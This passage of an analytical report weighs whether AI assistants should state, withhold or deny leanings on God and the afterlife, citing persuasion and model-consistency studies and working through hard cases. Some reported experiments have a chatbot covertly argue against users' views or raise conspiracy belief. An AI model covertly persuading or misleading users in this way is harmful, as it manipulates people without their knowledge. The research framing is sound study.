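Answering on request is just as honest, and it treats her as an adult. How much the answer helps depends on how reliable the assistant is. Suppose she is 97% confident that her mother's soul survives, and the assistant says it thinks the soul doesn't survive. If assistants are right about such questions 55% of the time, her confidence should fall only to 96%. If she thinks the assistant is an expert who is right 90% of the time, her confidence will fall to 78%. Nobody knows how often assistants are right about such questions, so an answer can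 easily influence her more than it should.

Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik (2025), in *Talking and Thinking with AI*, give a reason to expect this. Someone using a search engine has to compare and judge sources, while someone who asks a chatbot gets one complete, fluent answer that sounds expert. They cite evidence that people then spend less time checking other sources. But conversation can also help people reason. Willis (2026), in *Bridging the Divide*, argues that a language model offers a low-risk place to test arguments. A Catholic who would never admit her doubts to her sister could try them out on an assistant, which could argue either side without giving a verdict.

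An assistant that openly declines to say what it thinks is true better protects a user's own reasoning, but is somewhat less useful. This works only if the assistant declines every time. If it told mourners when it thought the dead lived on and otherwise stayed silent, they would soon learn that silence meant it didn't think so.

Denial sounds the most modest of the four. It tells her nothing about death, though, and it is honest only if it is true.

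### Teachers, doctors and chaplains

People in several professions withhold their opinions without lying about them. A religious studies teacher whose pupils ask whether she believes in God may say that she would rather not discuss it in class, without claiming to have no opinion. She may decline because she marks their essays, they have to attend, and some of them would copy her opinion to please her.

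Doctors volunteer their opinions about tumours, because patients come to them for that knowledge, but most keep their views about God out of the consultation. A hospital chaplain can sit with a dying atheist for an hour without mentioning the resurrection, but if she asks whether he believes in it, he will probably say yes.

Each of these professions supports a different policy, but none supports denial. The comparison with the teacher fails in one respect, because her friends know what she believes and can tell her if they think it is distorting her lessons. An assistant has no life outside its work, so if it always withheld its leanings, few people outside the company could check whether those leanings affected its answers. The company could solve this by measuring and publishing the leanings, so that critics could study them without the assistant having to tell a mourner about them.

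### Whether "I have no beliefs" is accurate

If belief requires consciousness, nobody can say with confidence whether an assistant has beliefs. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes what chatbots say about spiritual matters and their own minds as a kind of role play. On that account, a chatbot would be playing a role whether it said "I believe in God" or "I have no beliefs."

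Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, use a less demanding sense of "belief", in which a model believes a claim to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps explain and predict its behaviour. This is close to what this report means by "credence", and in this sense models do have leanings about religion.

AI models mostly lean towards unbelief. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, six models rated their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, in religious and scientific beliefs that real people held. Answering as themselves, they averaged between 2.10 and 3.38 for the religious beliefs and between 5.48 and 6.07 for the scientific ones. When they answered as the people who held the beliefs, their ratings for religion rose above 5. The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 models. According to Why Evolution Is True's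 *More biases of AI models* (2026), most gave more secular answers than the Western democracies they otherwise resembled.

Some of this leaning comes from training. The Economist also tested Talkie, a model trained only on pre-1931 text, which rated God as extremely important. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) gave survey questions to three small open models. On whether there is life after death, the models averaged −0.73 on a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), while people averaged +0.61. When the researchers undid the effect of safety training, the models' average rose to −0.07. When the researchers instead pushed the models towards claiming to be conscious, it rose to +0.53.

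Neither change gave the models a new argument about death, so the Catholic should be wary of treating −0.73 as the result of weighing the arguments. Larger models may behave differently, but their developers would have to show that they do.

The leanings are also only partly stable. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models 42 multiple-choice questions, including ones on God and free will, ten times each. Two runs of the same model gave different answers to 13% of the questions on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent, at 5%. But telling models that they were philosophers shifted their answers towards the view that reality has a spiritual side, and a long conversation between two copies of a model made determinism a more common answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions when there was no prior conversation. After such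 a conversation, it declined all 42, and in one refusal it objected to "performing certainty about things I'm uncertain about".

The way a question is posed can also change a model's answer. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, asked four families of models the same questions in many forms and measured how often each model gave its most common answer. The average was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for questions about opinions and values. On opinion questions, the models stayed consistent when the question was paraphrased (0.888), but much less so when the options were reordered (0.328).

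The language of a request may also affect which way an assistant leans. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. For each topic, a model argued for one side, argued for the other, and wrote neutrally. The researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the model's two extremes. The language of the request accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and all effects involving the choice of model accounted for 12%. However, 88% of the total variation came from differences between individual requests within the same language and topic. The study didn't test direct answers about God, but it suggests that an assistant might lean differently in Arabic and in English.

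Informal polls on the website of Opper, an AI company, show that a model's answer to a single question about God can be a poor guide to its views. In Opper's *Does God exist*, all four models voted no, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, the same model voted "I don't know" on whether the Christian God exists. These answers are inconsistent, because if there is no God, there is no Christian God. When Opper asked for the probability that a god exists, three models answered that no number was possible, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave 10–20% for a generic creator. In another *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models chose "I do not believe in existence of God" on the grounds that software lacks the inner life needed for faith. In that sense the statement is true of anything without an inner life, but most readers will take it for atheism.

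So it would be misleading for an assistant to say "I have no beliefs" or to say confidently "there is no God". An assistant that answers on request could tell the Catholic that models like it tend to give sceptical answers to her question, but that these answers change with the wording and partly reflect how companies trained the models. One that openly declines to answer could tell her the same things, except for which way the answers tend.

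### The argument from scale

An error in an assistant's verdict would reach people of every faith at once. Its advice would also make their opinions less independent, so their errors would cancel out less.

Suppose the errors in people's opinions have a correlation of 0.05. By the earlier formula, even a huge crowd is then worth 1/0.05, or 20, independent opinions. Now everyone consults the same assistant and gives its opinion a weight of 30%, keeping 70% for her own. If the assistant's errors are as large as a typical person's and unrelated to anyone else's, the correlation becomes

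(0.7² × 0.05 + 0.3²) / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.20

and the crowd is worth only about five independent opinions.

Each person still gains from the advice, because averaging her opinion with the assistant's cuts the variance of her error, a standard measure of its size, by 42%. But the variance of the crowd's average error more than doubles. Everyone could therefore have a good reason to consult the assistant, even though the group would be worse at finding the truth.

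The result depends on how accurate the assistant is. If the variance of its errors were a twentieth of a person's, the crowd's average would improve too, which is why it isn't a problem that everyone uses the same calculators. The argument from scale is therefore strongest on questions where no one can check the assistant's accuracy, such as those about God and the soul.

Competition between companies would help less than one might hope, because different companies' models often give similar answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that all eight models gave the same verdict, in every run, on 53 of the 119 positions they could endorse. Amayuelas and colleagues found that, across languages and topics, one model's neutral point tended to move with the average of the other ten (the correlation was 0.61).

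### How far conversation changes minds

The weight of 30% is invented. Experiments on persuasion give some idea of how much a chatbot can influence people, though they measure other things.

The largest effects come from studies of conspiracy theories. In experiments published in 2024, people described a theory they believed, and a chatbot argued against it with evidence tailored to their reasons for believing it. Belief fell by around one standard deviation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024), the effect hadn't worn off two months later.

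In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the cause by changing one feature of the conversation at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts or arguments. There was no substantial difference when they told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, instructed it to inform rather than persuade, or replaced the conversation with a single message.

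*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found, in three experiments with 2,724 Americans, that GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as it could lower it. A corrective conversation reversed the increase, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 955 people, also covered unsupported beliefs that involve no conspiracy. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that confidence in those beliefs fell by about 6 points out of 100, compared with 12 for conspiracies. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, a kind of belief often tied to religious identity, and found that belief fell substantially. *Brief chatbot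 interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found shifts that persisted about two weeks later, but it had only 53 participants. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* describes a study published in Nature in December 2025, in which short exchanges changed voters' preferences between candidates.

In nearly all of this research, researchers asked people to talk about a set subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment and eight weeks during it. In one group, it covertly argued against each person's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted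 the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Covert persuasion had little effect, partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the people in that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight afterwards, so it may fade. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.168 fell to 0.101 after three weeks.

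None of these experiments measured belief in God or an afterlife. The nearest evidence is an earlier study, cited by Zheng et al., in which exposure to robot preachers weakened people's religious commitment. But hearing a robot preach is very different from having a private conversation with an AI, and people may have been reacting to the robot rather than to anything it said.

The political results don't apply directly to religion. Facts were mainly what changed people's minds about conspiracy theories, and there are fewer decisive facts about the soul, so the effects on religious belief might be smaller. But the obstacle that limited covert persuasion disappears when a user raises the subject openly, as the Catholic does by asking what the assistant thinks. People send ChatGPT millions of requests about belief and meaning each week. The chatbots in these studies also argued a case, sometimes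 at length, and nobody seems to have tested the effect of a short answer like "I think probably not" with no argument attached.

### Withholding a conclusion also shapes belief

If an assistant had examined the arguments about survival after death carefully and reached the right answer, its silence would leave millions of people with a mistake it could have corrected. If their main adviser always declined to answer, they might also conclude that the question has no answer.

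*Just the Facts* strengthens this reply. If informing people changes their minds about as much as trying to persuade them does, an assistant that withholds its opinion but chooses which arguments to present still influences the user, who can't see where that influence comes from. If the assistant stated its leaning, the user could at least allow for it.

Someone who thinks an AI should keep its views to itself can answer that people left to decide on their own at least make different mistakes from one another. That is a good answer unless the AI's silence also shifts everyone's beliefs in the same direction, and nobody has measured whether it does.

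The reply succeeds where a conclusion is well supported, as with the age of the Earth. The studies of models' leanings count against applying it to God and the soul, because a conclusion that changes with the order in which the options are listed isn't yet well supported.

### Three people who can't wait

Some conversations force even an assistant that suspends judgement to make a choice. A mother whose son has just died may write, "Tell me he's all right." A Jehovah's Witness who is losing blood may refuse a transfusion. An eight-year-old may ask whether hell is real. The five positions lead to different answers to the religious question in each case.

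| Position | The mother | The patient | The child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciliationism | Her son may still exist, but nobody can promise it | God probably doesn't forbid transfusions, since few informed people think so | Hell is uncertain |
| Steadfast view | Probably or probably not, depending on the assistant's conclusion | The doctrine may be mistaken, if the arguments for it are poor | Yes or no, depending on its conclusion |
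| Hick's pluralism | Everyone is eventually united with ultimate reality | Salvation doesn't depend on this rule | Nobody suffers for ever |
| Multi-view answer | People believe several things about the dead | Witnesses and other Christians read the Bible differently here | Some people think so and others don't |
| Answer from within the tradition | What her own religion teaches | What Witnesses teach, and which treatments they leave to conscience | What the family's religion teaches |

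**The mother** hasn't asked for any of this. Defenders of all five positions could accept a first reply in which the assistant says it is sorry, asks about her son, and finds out whether someone is with her. If he was ill, the assistant can also say that his illness can't hurt him any more. "He's at peace" is a stronger claim, since some believers think the dead face judgement or another difficult life. If she has used the language of a faith, the assistant can respond with what that faith teaches and say whose teaching it is.

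The positions lead to different replies if she asks, "But do you believe he's somewhere?" The theist assistant described earlier could sincerely say "probably", but the naturalist one couldn't. Openly declining to answer seems kinder and more accurate. The assistant could say that it doesn't know, that its opinion on this shouldn't carry much weight, and that it would like to hear what she and her son believed.

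The patient needs medical facts whichever position is right. The assistant should tell her, without waiting to be asked, that she could die without a transfusion, that her doctors can estimate the risk, and that she should ask them now about alternatives. It should explain that a competent adult can generally refuse treatment, and suggest that she speak to a doctor alone in case relatives or elders are pressuring her. If the patient were a young child, it should say that courts in many countries can overrule the parents' refusal.

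This case gives the best argument for volunteering a religious verdict, because her life may depend on a doctrine that the assistant thinks is false. But suppose she is 95% confident in the doctrine. A verdict from an adviser who is right 55% of the time should lower her confidence to about 94%, which would hardly change her decision. The verdict could save her only if she gave it more weight than its reliability justifies. She can examine arguments for herself, however, so the assistant can offer to explain how other Christians understand the biblical command to abstain from blood, and she can accept or decline.

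Developers also have reason to be cautious because a model's tendency to correct this patient could come partly from her religion's reputation. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* found that at least five of six leading models gave strongly worded replies in 10% or more of the conversations about joining or leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses.

**The child** may hear "nobody knows" as "you might go to hell." All five positions allow the assistant to ask why she wants to know, because a child who has just heard about hell at school needs a different reply from one whose uncle has threatened her with it. The assistant can tell her that people disagree about hell, that many who believe in it also believe God is fair to children, and that she can talk to a parent or another adult she trusts. If an adult at home is frightening her, it should suggest someone outside the home.

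A naturalist assistant might say no to end her fear, but that would set a machine's opinion against her parents' teaching when she can't judge either. An assistant answering from within the family's tradition could make her fear worse if the tradition's teaching is frightening. It can tell her what her family's religion teaches without adding detail she hasn't asked for, but it should never tell a frightened child that she is going to hell.

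### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could recruit people who already want to ask an assistant about God or death, and randomly assign each to one of the four policies. They would record each person's credence before the conversation, just after it and two months later. They would also test whether people could explain the best arguments on both sides, and whether opinions within each group had become more alike.

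A trial would need about 120 people for each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one the open conversation produced in the basic-income experiment. It would need about 13,600 to detect one as small as the covert effect. The larger trial might be worth running, because a shift too small to notice in one person could still matter across millions of conversations.

An assistant would have little reason to refuse users who ask for its opinion if that opinion influenced them no more than a stranger's would. If it influenced them much more, and a warning about the assistant's reliability didn't reduce that influence, openly declining would be safer. A loss of skill in explaining both sides would also be a reason not to give an opinion, even if people's beliefs stayed the same.

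The other test needs no human participants. A developer could ask an assistant about God and the afterlife in a hundred wordings and many languages, with the options in every order, and publish how much its answers varied. If the probability it gave to life after death stayed near 0.3, it would have a view that it could disclose or withhold. If the probability ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, the truthful reply to the Catholic would be that it has no settled view, and its developers would have no verdict to disclose.
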